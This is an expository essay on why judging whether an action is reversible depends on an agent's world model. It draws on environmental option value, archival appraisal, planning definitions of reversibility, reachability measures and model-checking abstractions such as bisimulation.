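# Why reversibility depends on which world model an agent uses

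## World models, states and undoing an action

An action is reversible, in the everyday sense, if whoever took it can afterwards put things back as they were. The concept is used in environmental policy, law, automated planning and the design of AI systems. Yet the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that it "remains poorly defined". Much of the difficulty is that "as they were" has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to describe the situation, and two reasonable descriptions can give opposite answers about whether an action is reversible.

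Suppose a clerk photocopies a letter, files the photocopy in another room, returns the original to its drawer and later burns it. If she keeps track of texts, she can undo the loss by putting the photocopy in the drawer, which then holds the same text as before. If she keeps track of sheets of paper, she cannot undo it, because the sheet that the sender wrote on is ash.

### The parts of a world model

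A *world model* is an agent's description of what situations are possible, what actions it has and what each action leads to. The agent here is the clerk, but it could equally be a government department or a computer program. Each situation that the model tells apart from the others is a *state*, and all the states together make up the *state space*. Once the photocopy is in its folder, a model of sheets needs three states to follow the story, while a model of texts manages with two:

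| Model of sheets | Model of texts |
|---|---|
| Original in the drawer, photocopy in the folder | Text in the drawer |
| Original gone, photocopy in the folder, drawer empty | No text in the drawer |
| Original gone, photocopy in the drawer | Text in the drawer |

An *action* is something the clerk can do, such as burning the original or fetching the photocopy. A *transition* is the change from one state to another that an action causes. In the model of sheets, burning leads from the top row to the middle row, fetching leads from the middle row to the bottom row, and no action leads back to the top row. In the model of texts, burning leads from "text in the drawer" to "no text in the drawer", and fetching leads back to "text in the drawer".

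The two models also differ in *ontology*, the kinds of things and properties a world model uses to describe situations. One uses sheets, ink and places, and the other uses texts and places. Models with the same ontology can still have different state spaces. For example, two clerks may both think in terms of sheets while only one keeps track of whether a sheet lies face up.

In the table, the model of texts is the *coarse model* and the model of sheets is the *fine model*, because the model of texts merges situations that the model of sheets keeps apart. The *abstraction map* is the function that sends each fine state to the coarse state containing it, which corresponds to reading the table from left to right. A *cell* is a set of fine states that the coarse model treats as one state. The top and bottom rows form a cell because the text is in the drawer in both. The labels are relative, so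 the model of sheets would be coarse compared with a model that tracked every fibre of the paper.

Every agent has to merge some situations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. The agent has to rely on high-level models that contain things like tables and chairs, and these may not fit neatly with its more detailed models. The paper adds that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models. An agent's cells, the groups of situations it merges, therefore have to represent the things it values as well as save storage.

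Those values may be unclear. Suppose the clerk's only instruction was to "look after the correspondence". Her employer may have meant the texts, for the information in them, or the sheets, because his mother wrote on them. Or he may have wanted evidence for a lawsuit, in which case handwriting and ink matter but a coffee stain on the back does not. Each reading is a *value interpretation*, a candidate account of what an agent's values refer to, and so of which differences between situations matter. Each also divides the fine states into cells differently. The original and the photocopy are interchangeable only on the first reading.

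### Keeping options open

People want a test of reversibility mainly because they are often unsure what is valuable. If the clerk keeps the original letter, she can still burn it next year, but burning it now removes that choice. If a historian arrives in the meantime with a question that can be answered only by examining the ink, the clerk can use this new information only if the letter still exists. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option value*. Sunstein gives the example of people who are not at all sure that they want another child but may still do a great deal to preserve the possibility.

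Economists worked out the idea in 1974 for land and forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect development decisions. Their example, as Sunstein recounts it, was a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris whose construction threatened public forests.

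Suppose a planner works out the average benefit of logging a forest and the average benefit of preserving it, over all the ways the future might go, and picks the larger. If she preserves the forest and later learns what it is worth, she can still choose whichever use has turned out better, but if she logs it now, she can no longer act on what she learns. A choice made with that information is on average at least as good as one made without it, so she should add a bonus to the value of preservation that her averages leave out. Henry concluded that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this on human subjects and report strong support for it, finding that people who expect more information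 before their later choices commit themselves less today.

Arrow and Fisher called the bonus "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older "option value" that depends on aversion to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, drops the "quasi" and shows that the bonus can be zero but never negative. He also explains that postponing a decision has value only if the agent learns something in the meantime and still has the choice when it does. A clerk whom no historian will ever visit would learn nothing by waiting, so the bonus is zero.

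The bonus also doesn't settle the decision by itself, because storage and forgone timber cost money. Sunstein adds that both sides may involve irreversible losses. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions spends capital it will not recover, while one that does not cut them adds gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Here the rule "prefer what you can take back" doesn't favor either course, and the agent has to compare the likelihood and size of the losses.

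AI developers have taken up a related line of thought. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, accepts that humanity will get some things wrong in the transition to powerful AI but insists that it must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from a written specification of their behaviour, includes a specification with a more demanding instruction, which is to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance where consequences may be irreversible. This goes beyond the economists' argument, which favours the cautious action only where it has the higher expected value once the agent counts what it will learn. *SIGMA*'s reason for the instruction, that bad but recoverable errors leave room for correction, is closer to option value.

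### Which differences count

All this advice presupposes that the agent can tell which of its actions it could undo. In the forest models, this information is given. Fisher's version has a tract of land, two periods and a choice between preserving and developing, and it assumes that development is irreversible, so the question of whether a replanted forest would count as the old one doesn't arise. It does arise in practice because, as Sunstein notes, people can restore even lost forests, sometimes at great expense. A hiker may eventually be content with the new trees, but a biologist who studied the old ones will not be.

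The assumption does little harm where everybody agrees on what the forest is for. But avoiding irreversible steps is meant as a hedge for an agent that does not know which differences matter, and the agent cannot test whether a step is irreversible without first specifying which differences count. The clerk wants to avoid irreversible steps because she does not know whether the paper matters, yet she has to decide whether it matters before she can tell if burning the letter is irreversible.

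If a clerk counts every difference between states, none of her actions are reversible. Sunstein observes that whether an act is irreversible "depends on how it is characterized", and that every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description because time moves only one way. An afternoon spent playing tennis, for example, can't be spent at work instead. By that standard, keeping a letter is as irreversible as burning it, so the clerk can't choose between them by preferring the reversible action. Counting no differences is just as useless, because her model then has only one state. Every action leads back to that state, so even burning the letter counts as reversible.

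*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on software agents built on language models, sorts actions by whether the agent can roll them back. One class covers actions that have no exact inverse but can be followed by a compensating action that leaves the world in a state "acceptable under the new specification". This classification is usable, but it needs a specification that says what is acceptable.

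Archivists have faced the clerk's problem in practice. In 1979 the US National Archives and Records Service began to consider replacing paper records on a large scale with miniaturised or other copies, and it set up a committee to decide which originals had to be kept. The result, *Intrinsic Value in Archival Material* (1982), lists nine qualities that can make the original physical form the only acceptable one, including unusual paper, inks or seals, value for exhibitions, and doubts about authenticity that a physical examination could settle. In one example, the committee found none of these qualities in a foot of correspondence from 1943 to 1946 about prisoners of war who worked on American farms. No statute required the originals and nothing prevented good copies, so the committee concluded that the office holding the letters could duplicate them and ask to dispose of the paper. But it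 decided that the original photographs, films and sound recordings from Project Blue Book, the US Air Force's investigation of unidentified flying objects, had to be kept because people might want to test whether they were genuine.

In both examples the proposed action was to copy the record and discard the original, but the archivists judged differently in each case whether the original and the copy belong in one cell. The committee acknowledged that such judgments may vary between archivists and from one generation to the next, and that nobody can foresee which documents people will come to question. The choice has since become routine. *The Last Appraisal* (Potter, 2026) describes how US agencies may now digitise a permanent paper record and destroy the original before it reaches the National Archives, unless an exclusion applies, such as intrinsic value or a date before 1950.

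The archivists' procedure suggests that the problem is not completely circular. They needed a list of the differences that might matter to someone, but they did not need to know how valuable a letter was or rank it against other letters. Such a list is less than a full account of what is valuable, though it still contains a good deal of information about what people value.

### Sameness and dynamics

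A test of reversibility needs two separate things from a world model. The *sameness relation* is the rule that says which situations count as the same state, and so divides the fine states into cells. The *dynamics* specify which actions exist and where they lead. Both appear in research on automated planning. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper about a standard language for planning problems, calls an action reversible if there is a way to undo all its effects, and its formal definition names a set of states and a set of actions.

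A change in either the sameness relation or the available actions can be enough to change whether an action counts as reversible. Switching from texts to sheets changed the sameness relation but not what the clerk could do. Suppose instead that the sameness relation stays the same, but the clerk doesn't know about the photocopy because a colleague made it. Her model still tracks texts, but it doesn't include fetching the copy, so burning the letter counts as irreversible even though the photocopy is still in the folder in the other room.

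An agent can be wrong about how the world works or about what counts as restoring it, and the two mistakes call for different remedies. If the clerk believes she can fetch the photocopy but a cleaner has thrown it out, her model of the dynamics is wrong, and she can discover this by walking to the other room. If she treats the photocopy as good enough but her employer wanted his mother's handwriting, she has to learn something about her employer, which she can't do by inspecting the drawer or the folder. An agent may therefore understand how the world works and still misjudge what it can undo.

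The sameness relation does not determine the dynamics of a coarse model, either. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012), which studies how planning programs can save work by merging states, treats the accuracy of a merged model as depending on how its designer defines the actions, transitions and costs between the merged states. Suppose that the clerk has burnt the original letter, put the photocopy in the drawer and then burnt that too. The drawer is empty after each fire, so the model of texts represents both situations as the single state "no text in the drawer". But she could fetch a copy after the first fire, while none is left after the second. The designer has to decide what fetching leads to from that single state, and if the answer is "text in the drawer", the model will show the second fire as reversible too.

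## Exact definitions of a reversible action

The most exact definitions of reversibility come from automated planning, a branch of computer science that studies programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Knowing which actions it can undo helps such a program avoid dead ends, which are states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. If the goal was reachable before a reversible action, it is still reachable afterward, because the program can undo the action. Because the definitions don't rely on common sense, it is easy to see where they use the sameness relation and the dynamics.

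### Facts, states and actions

STRIPS, a standard language for planning problems, describes a situation by listing facts. A *fact* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the package is in the truck". A state is the set of facts that are true, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action consists of three lists: the facts that must be true before the agent can take it (its *preconditions*), the facts it makes true (its *additions*) and the facts it makes false (its *deletions*). To find the state an action leads to, a program removes the deletions from the current state, puts in the additions and leaves every other fact alone:

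new state = (old state − deletions) + additions

Loading a package, for instance, requires and deletes "the package is at the depot" and adds "the package is in the truck".

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, proposed a general definition that covers several older ones. It starts from a set of states, S. An action is *S-reversible* if, for every state in S in which the agent can take it, some sequence of available actions leads from the result back to that state. This is *exact return*: the final set of facts has to be identical to the original, with nothing missing and nothing added. The main variants are:

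- *Uniform reversibility*: one sequence of actions, the *reverse plan*, leads back to the original state from wherever in S the agent took the action. Without this requirement, each state may need a different way back.
- *Universal reversibility*: S contains every state that the model allows.
- *Reversibility within a planning task*: S contains only the states that the agent can get to from the task's starting state.

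Earlier researchers had worked with particular versions of the definition. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) looked for reverse plans for an agent that reaches an unintended state partway through a task and wants to go back. They point out that this differs from ordinary planning because the agent generally does not know which state it must return to. A reverse plan deals with this because the same steps work whichever state the agent came from.

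*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) presents ways to check whether an action can be undone, both in the states where an agent can take it and in a chosen subset of those states. According to Chrpa, Faber and Morak in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, that work considers only states reachable from the starting state. Chrpa, Faber and Morak define reversibility using only the variables and actions, so their definitions don't depend on where the agent starts.

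The set S is therefore part of the definition. "Is this action reversible?" has no exact meaning until someone says from which states.

### A lamp switch

Suppose a model of a lamp contains two facts, "on" and "off". "Turn on" requires and deletes "off" and adds "on". "Turn off" requires and deletes "on" and adds "off". Two facts can form four states, and the agent can take "turn on" in the two that contain "off":

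| State before | After "turn on" | After "turn off" | Back to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {off} | {on} | {off} | Yes |
| {on, off} | {on} | {off} | No |

If S contains only the states in which exactly one fact is true, "turn on" is uniformly S-reversible, with "turn off" as the reverse plan. If S contains all four states, "turn on" is not S-reversible, because an agent that has left {on, off} can only alternate between {on} and {off}, however many actions it takes.

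The model doesn't include the fact that a lamp can't be both on and off, so the definition treats "on" and "off" as two labels that can both be true. The designer can rule out the state {on, off} by restricting S, or by starting the task in {off}, from which the agent never reaches {on, off}. The designer can also replace the two facts with a single variable, "lamp", whose value is either on or off. Chrpa and colleagues use variables of this kind. With them, "turn on" becomes universally and uniformly reversible because {on, off} no longer exists, even though the lamp itself works the same way as before.

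The table also shows why the undo fails. "Turn on" leads from both {off} and {on, off} to {on}, and a fixed sequence of "turn on" and "turn off" that starts in {on} can end in only one state. More generally, if a deterministic action sends two states of S to the same result, no single reverse plan can restore both. If the model also had an action that added "off" to {on}, an agent could return to either starting state, but only if it had a record of which one it had left.

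Chrpa and colleagues prove that if an action's preconditions mention every variable it changes, the action is universally and uniformly reversible exactly when it has a reverse plan that uses only variables in those preconditions. A reverse plan that depended on any other variable would fail from at least one starting state. In their example, a truck on one-way roads drives from A to B and can return through C. The return route works whatever the values of the other variables, so the drive is universally and uniformly reversible.

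Now suppose that a truck may only drive to a free place. The route back fails when another truck is parked at C, so a single plan no longer reverses the drive from every state. The drive is still uniformly reversible if S contains only states in which C is free. If there were a second route back through D, the truck could also return whenever D was free. The drive would then be reversible from more states, but not uniformly, because the driver would have to choose the route based on which place was free.

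### A fact that nothing deletes

Suppose the lamp model gains a third fact, "has been used", which "turn on" adds and no action deletes. If the agent starts in {off} and turns the lamp on and off again, it ends in {off, has been used}, which is a different state. "Turn on" is now irreversible in every state where "has been used" is false. In {off, has been used}, it is as reversible as before, so only the first use of the lamp is irreversible.

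A shop that gives refunds only on unused lamps would want its model to include whether a lamp has been used, while somebody who only wants to read in bed would not. Leaving out this fact makes the model coarser, and an action that is reversible in a coarse model may not be reversible in a finer one.

Planning researchers call an action *S-irreversible* if, whichever state in S the agent takes it in, the agent cannot get back to that state. This is stronger than "not S-reversible", which requires only one state in S where that is true. In the model with three facts, "turn on" is neither universally reversible nor universally irreversible, so a plain yes or no would mislead.

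### Adding an action

As with the clerk's photocopy, adding one action can make another reversible. An earlier paper on the same problem, Eiter, Erdem and Faber's *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, describes an agent that moves blocks by throwing them. Its aim is poor, so a block may land anywhere, and no fixed sequence of throws is sure to put it back. If the agent can also carry a block safely to a chosen place, then wherever the block landed, the agent can undo the throw by carrying it back to its old position.

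The paper also extends the definition from single actions to sequences. If an agent throws a block, carries it, throws it again and carries it somewhere else, it can undo all four moves by carrying the block once, back to where it began. Eiter and colleagues add that a sequence may have a reverse plan even when they can find none for its individual actions. An agent that checks each action separately can therefore wrongly conclude that the sequence is irreversible.

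### Actions with uncertain results

Throwing a block is a *non-deterministic* action, one that can have several results. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extended the planning definitions to such actions. The agent now needs a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each state, because it cannot know in advance which states it will pass through.

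An action is *weakly reversible* if, whatever its result, a policy gives the agent some chance of getting back to the original state. It is *strongly reversible* if a policy guarantees that the agent eventually gets back. This guarantee assumes fairness, meaning that every possible effect of an action has a nonzero chance each time the agent takes it. Then even the agent that can only throw blocks can strongly reverse a throw, by throwing the block until it lands in its old place.

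Med and colleagues illustrate the difference with an action that airs a room by opening both the door and the window. In the first version of the model, closing the window may break it, and no action mends a broken window, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. In the second version, the window cannot break if the agent closes the door first. Closing the door sometimes fails, but the agent can try again, so airing the room is strongly reversible from the state in which both were closed.

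The choice of S matters here too. If the door was already open before the airing, the action is only weakly reversible even in the second version. The model has no action that opens the door alone, so to end with the door open and the window closed, the agent has to close the window in a draught and risk breaking it.

A coin toss is strongly reversible because the agent can keep tossing until the coin shows its original side again. But no single policy works for both starting states, because a policy chooses actions based only on the current state. When the coin shows heads, the agent can't tell from that state whether the coin started on heads or tails.

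### From single actions to whole classes

These definitions concern particular actions on particular objects, such as loading one package into one truck. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, extends them to *action schemas*, which are templates such as "load a package into a truck at a location". A condition on states replaces S. The schema is reversible if, for every finite set of objects and every state that meets the condition, each action made by filling in the template is reversible.

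The definition of uniform reversibility also specifies which objects each step of the reverse plan uses. For example, the agent has to unload the same package from the same truck at the same location. Otherwise, one undo template could stand for different sequences of actions in different states. Working with schemas lets a program check loading once instead of checking every combination of package, truck and location. The result then also holds for packages the agent has never encountered, provided that the schema describes them correctly.

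*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking reversibility is as hard as planning (PSPACE-complete) for actions without chance effects and for weak reversibility. Checking strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model. For schemas, Morak and colleagues prove that no program can decide every case. The problem becomes decidable for a fixed set of objects (ExpSpace-complete), and it is again only as hard as ordinary planning when one reverse plan must work in all states.

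### Reachability as a number

Weak reversibility sets no minimum on the chance of getting back, and strong reversibility sets no limit on how long it takes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a measure that takes account of both. Their subject is how to keep AI agents that learn from rewards from causing needless disruption. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

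R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y when it follows that policy. The *discount* γ is a number greater than 0 and at most 1. E is the average over chance outcomes, and "max" means the agent uses the policy with the highest average. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. To judge an action, one calculates R from the state after it back to the state before it.

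With γ set to 1, the number of steps no longer matters, and R becomes the highest probability of ever arriving:

R(x; y) = max_π P(N < ∞)

This version of the measure can express the planning definitions. In a model with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, an action is weakly reversible if R is above 0 from each of its possible results, and strongly reversible if R is 1 from each.

Discounting can give a delay and a risk of permanent loss nearly the same score. Suppose closing a door works half the time and the agent can keep trying. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of the closed door satisfies R = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × R), so R is about 0.82. Suppose also that closing a window works nine times out of ten but otherwise breaks it for good. The closed window's reachability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Without the discount, the scores are 1 and 0.9, because the agent is certain to close the door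 eventually but has a one in ten chance of breaking the window. The undiscounted version therefore suits someone who cares about permanent loss but not delay.

A test environment used by Krakovna and colleagues shows how strict exact return can be. An agent on a small grid has to push a box out of its way. If it pushes the box down, the box gets stuck in a corner, but if it pushes the box right, it can push it back afterwards. Both moves still count as irreversible, because the agent's own position is part of the state, and after pushing the box back the agent is standing on the other side of it. They propose relative reachability instead, which measures how much an action reduces access to all states, not just one.

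Another response is to change the sameness relation, for example by ignoring where the agent stands. Pushing the box to the right would then be reversible, because the agent could make a *return to the cell*, meaning a return to a state that counts as the same as the original without being identical to it. Daum and colleagues loosen the requirement differently, by checking whether the agent can always get back to a state at least as good as the original. This is not a sameness relation because it works in only one direction. Reaching a better state would count as a return, but going from that better state to the original would not.

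### What every definition takes from the model

The basic planning definitions require exact return and allow any number of steps at any cost, though a definition could set these conditions differently. If the model leaves money out, a reverse plan that spends all the agent's money is as good as a free one. If the model includes money and the agent can't earn it back, the same plan fails because the agent ends up poorer than it started. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether money is part of what the agent must restore or only a cost of restoring the rest.

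In all, a verdict depends on five things that the model, or the person using it, has to supply:

| What has to be specified | A case in which it changes the verdict |
|---|---|
| States: which situations the model contains, and which of them belong to S | "Turn on" is reversible if S leaves out {on, off} |
| Sameness: what counts as being back | Pushing the box to the right is reversible if the agent's own position doesn't count |
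| Available actions | A fixed plan can undo a throw once the agent can also carry blocks |
| Time and cost allowed | A truck that has to return in one step cannot take the route through C |
| Required probability | In the first model of the room, airing is reversible if some chance of return is enough, but not if the return must be certain |

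## When a verdict carries over between a coarse and a fine model

A coarse model and a fine model of the same world can give different verdicts on whether an action is reversible because they use different sameness relations, or because they represent the agent's options and their consequences differently. Changing only the sameness relation can shift the verdict in only one direction, so the direction of a disagreement is a clue to its cause.

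### Changing only the sameness relation

Suppose a fine model's states, actions and transitions stay fixed, and a sameness relation groups its states into cells. An action that leads from state s to state s′ is reversible under that relation if the agent can get from s′ to some state in the same cell as s. If every cell holds a single state, the agent must return to s itself. Otherwise, it only has to return to the cell containing s.

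When some cells are split into smaller ones, any action that is reversible with the new cells was already reversible with the old ones. Reversibility with the new cells means that the agent can get from s′ to a state t in the same new cell as s. That cell lies inside an old one, so s and t were also in the same old cell, and the same moves counted as a return before the split.

It follows that an action that is irreversible with large cells stays irreversible however the cells are split. Without the photocopy, burning the letter would have destroyed the text for good, and tracking the paper or ink more closely could not have made the burning reversible. Splitting cells can, however, make a reversible action irreversible, as it does when the clerk stops counting texts and starts counting sheets.

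The argument also covers the probability, time and cost of return, because any policy that reaches the small cell has by then reached the large one around it. As cells shrink, the highest probability of return cannot rise, and the shortest time and lowest cost cannot fall. The same holds for S-reversibility, provided S remains the same set of fine states.

The extreme case is an action that never leaves a cell, the set of fine states that the coarse model treats as one. For example, a machine might swap the original letter for the photocopy and shred the original in one step. The action is reversible in the model of texts, where nothing has changed, but irreversible in the model of sheets, where the original is permanently lost.

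The result requires each cell of one relation to lie inside a cell of the other. Suppose one clerk tracks the text in a drawer and another tracks the number of sheets. If a one-page letter in the drawer burns, the first clerk would accept a two-page transcript as a replacement and the second would accept a blank page, but each would reject the other's choice. Neither relation is finer than the other, so either can give the stricter verdict.

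Sometimes an action is irreversible in the coarse model and reversible in the fine one. The difference in cells can't explain this by itself, so the dynamics must differ too. The fine model may include an action that the coarse one lacks, such as fetching a photocopy that a colleague made. The designer of the coarse model may have left out a transition. Or a single coarse transition may summarise fine states that behave differently, and the summary may be too cautious or an average. So if an agent merely splits its cells and then finds that it can undo an action it had thought irreversible, it has learned about what it can do rather than about which differences matter.

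### Two ways to draw the arrows

So far, the agent could look up every path in the fine model, but fine models are often too large to search, which is why agents use coarse ones. The same problem arises in *model checking*, in which a program searches the states of a hardware or software design to check whether the design has a required property. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) merged states to check a circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states.

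A program that searches only the coarse model needs arrows between cells, and the members of a cell may not all have the same moves. For now, let an arrow stand for a move that the agent can choose to make, and let each move have one result. There are two natural rules:

- The *permissive rule* draws an arrow from cell A to cell B if some member of A has a move to some member of B.
- The *cautious rule* draws the arrow only if every member of A has a move to some member of B.

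Grumberg (2022), in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, calls the resulting arrows "may" and "must" transitions. In the clerk's case, the cell "no text in the drawer" covers both the situation after the first fire, when she can fetch a photocopy, and the situation after the second, when she can't. Only the permissive rule therefore draws an arrow from this cell to "text in the drawer".

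Under the permissive rule, replacing each state on a path in the fine model with its cell gives a path in the coarse model. So if the coarse model has no path from B back to A, the fine model has no path from any state in B to any state in A. If an action is irreversible in the permissive model, the agent therefore cannot return in the fine model to the exact state it left, or to any other state in the same cell.

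The cautious rule supports the opposite verdict, that an action is reversible. Suppose its arrows lead from B through C to A. The agent can then move into C from anywhere in B, and into A from anywhere in C. So if an action is reversible in the cautious model, the agent can return to the cell it left, but it may arrive at a different member of that cell.

The other two verdicts guarantee nothing. A path back in the permissive model may have no counterpart in the fine one, and the cautious model may lack a path back only because one state in a cell lacks the needed transition. The designer doesn't have to get the arrows exactly right, though. Extra arrows in the permissive model and missing arrows in the cautious one leave both guarantees intact but make the useful verdicts rarer.

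Clarke and colleagues prove something more general about permissive models, that any property of all paths that holds in the coarse model also holds in the fine one. "Whatever the agent does, it never gets back to A" is such a property, but "some path leads back to A" is not. They warn that merging states adds behaviour to a model, so a path in the coarse model may not exist in the fine one. To rule out deadlock, for instance, a designer has to prove the stronger property that the system makes progress. In a footnote, one of the three authors welcomes this, preferring "systems that will do something useful to those that might".

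The effect of extra arrows in a coarse model depends on whether the agent chooses the moves. Grumberg gives the example of a US traffic light that turns from red to green to yellow and back to red. If a coarse model merges green and yellow into "go", the permissive rule adds an arrow from "go" to itself, because green leads to yellow. The coarse model then contains a run in which the light never turns red again, although the real light always does. A driver waiting for red doesn't choose these moves, so the extra arrow makes a return to red look less certain than it is. When the agent does choose the moves, extra arrows make a return look easier than it is.

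The cautious rule also has a gap, because it requires every member of a cell to have some move into the next cell but allows different members to need different moves. Suppose a cabinet has one of two locks that look identical from outside, and each jams if someone tries the wrong key. Either lock can be opened, but a clerk who can't tell them apart doesn't know which key to use. The designer can close the gap by labelling each arrow with an action and drawing it only if that action works from every member. A coarse path back is then a single sequence of actions that returns the agent to the cell whichever state it is in, much like the reverse plans in the planning literature.

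### Three small cases

Let the fine states a1 and a2 make up cell A, and b1 and b2 make up cell B. The agent can always move from a1 to b1 and from a2 to b2. Three cases differ only in the ways back:

| Case | Ways back | Verdict on a1 → b1, permissive model | Verdict on a1 → b1, cautious model | What the agent can do from b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 → a2, b2 → a2 | Reversible | Reversible | Get back to A, but not to a1 |
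| 2 | b2 → a2 | Reversible | Irreversible | Never get back to A |
| 3 | b1 → a1 | Reversible | Irreversible | Get back to a1 itself |

Case 1 is the story of the letter without the second fire. The original is in the drawer (a1) until the clerk burns it, which leaves the drawer empty (b1). She then fetches the photocopy and puts it in the drawer (a2). After that, she can take it to her desk (b2) and put it back repeatedly. Both coarse models are right that the text can return to the drawer, though neither represents the loss of the original.

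For the second case, consider a filing cabinet that locks when it shuts and has only one key. Cell A is "open" and cell B is "locked". In a1 the key is inside the cabinet, and in a2 it is in the clerk's pocket. If the clerk shuts the cabinet with the key inside, she can't open it again. The permissive model still has an arrow from "locked" to "open", because she can open the cabinet when the key is in her pocket.

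Case 3 is the same cabinet with the labels exchanged, so in a1 the key is now in the clerk's pocket. She can open the cabinet and return to exactly the state she started in, but the cautious model has no arrow from "locked" to "open", because the key might have been inside. Since cases 2 and 3 differ only in their labels, they produce identical coarse models. The clerk therefore can't tell from the coarse arrows whether she will lock herself out, and has to find out where the key is.

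Grumberg describes a way to check whether a coarse path is real. A program follows the path step by step in the fine model, tracking the set of fine states the agent could have reached. If the set becomes empty before the path ends, the path is *spurious*. In one example, 12 fine states form four cells, and a coarse path runs through all of them. The sets are {1, 2, 3}, then {4, 5, 6}, then {9}, then the empty set, so the path fails after the third cell. The program then splits the third cell to separate the states where the real paths stop from those that produced the misleading arrow to the fourth, and searches again. For the cabinet in case 2, the program starts from b1, finds no move into A and splits "locked" according to where the key is. These checks use only the part of the fine model around the path, so they usually take less computation than a full search.

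Researchers in automated planning had also met misleading coarse paths. *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, by Bäckström and Jonsson, compares several methods that first solve a simplified problem and then fill in the details. One widely used method draws exactly the permissive arrows. In *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, Yang, Tenenberg and Woods show that their planner has the *monotonic property*: if a detailed solution exists, so does a coarse one of similar structure. This is the planning counterpart of the permissive guarantee. *The Downward Refinement Property*, by Bacchus and Yang (1991), studies the other direction. An abstraction has this property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the planner can fill in the details of any coarse solution without going back to choose another. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical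 Problem Solving*, they later called this a strong requirement that "is not often met in practice".

When the property fails, a planner loses time because it has to discard the coarse plan and try another. This does no harm, since the planner hasn't acted yet. But an agent that relies on a coarse plan for undoing an action may discover the problem only after it has taken the action. It therefore has reason to work out in detail how to undo the action before taking it, even if it leaves other parts of its plan vague.

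### Using both rules at once

An agent can draw both sets of arrows over the same cells. If cautious arrows lead back to the starting cell, the action is reversible. If only permissive arrows do, the answer is "unknown". If neither kind does, the action is irreversible. Grumberg presents a theorem that covers this scheme: any definite answer from a model with both kinds of arrow also holds in the fine model, while an indefinite answer means the model is too coarse.

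Models with two kinds of arrow go back to *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988), which used them to specify how a program should behave. In these *modal transition systems*, some transitions are required in every finished version of the program and others are optional. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a measuring device that must answer requests by reading its sensor and may also keep a log. Making a specification more exact turns some optional transitions into required ones and removes others. Splitting the cells of a coarse model can likewise turn some merely permissive arrows into cautious ones and remove others, but it can also create new arrows that are only permissive.

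Splitting the cabinet's "locked" state into "locked, key in pocket" and "locked, key inside" settles whether the clerk can get back from each. But "open" now has permissive arrows to both, so the verdict on shutting the cabinet stays "unknown" until she splits "open" in the same way. Her model then has all four fine states again, though it can still leave out everything else about the cabinet, such as its colour and how many letters it holds.

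If she only wants the cabinet open again and doesn't care where the key is for its own sake, a1 and a2 count as the same to her. She then needs two divisions of the fine states. The first groups them into cells that count as being back, and the second, which is at least as fine, has enough detail to predict whether she can get there. An agent that kept only the distinctions it cared about would omit the key from its model and lock itself out of the cabinet.

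Some returns remain hard to establish even with both kinds of arrow. The lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) include a property that designers often want: from every state a system can reach, some continuation leads to a reset state. This mixes "every" with "some", so neither rule alone can confirm it. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) shows that the abstraction frameworks of its time were inherently incomplete for such mixed properties, and for properties that only require some path to exist. It addresses this by letting a search replace a coarse state with a set of more precise ones where needed. That would help if the key were either in the clerk's pocket or with a porter. She can get back in both cases, but her first step leads to a different cell in each, so there is no arrow to either cell under the cautious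 rule.

### When the coarse verdict is exactly right

The two rules give the same arrows if all the members of a cell can move to the same cells. More exactly, whenever s1 and s2 count as the same and s1 has a move to t1, s2 must have a move to some t2 that counts as the same as t1. A sameness relation with this property is a *bisimulation*.

With a bisimulation, coarse verdicts about cells are exactly right. A permissive arrow from B to A means that some member of B has a move into A. By the definition of bisimulation, every other member has one too, so the arrow also satisfies the cautious rule. Both guarantees then apply to the same model, and no verdict is "unknown".

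One example is a counter that only goes up, with a coarse model that records only whether the number is odd or even. Each button press switches the parity, whatever the exact number, so this is a bisimulation. Pressing the button is reversible in the coarse model because a second press restores the old parity. This verdict is correct, but the counter will never show the old number again. Case 1 above is also a bisimulation, and the original letter was lost there. A model can therefore predict cells perfectly and still miss every loss that happens inside them.

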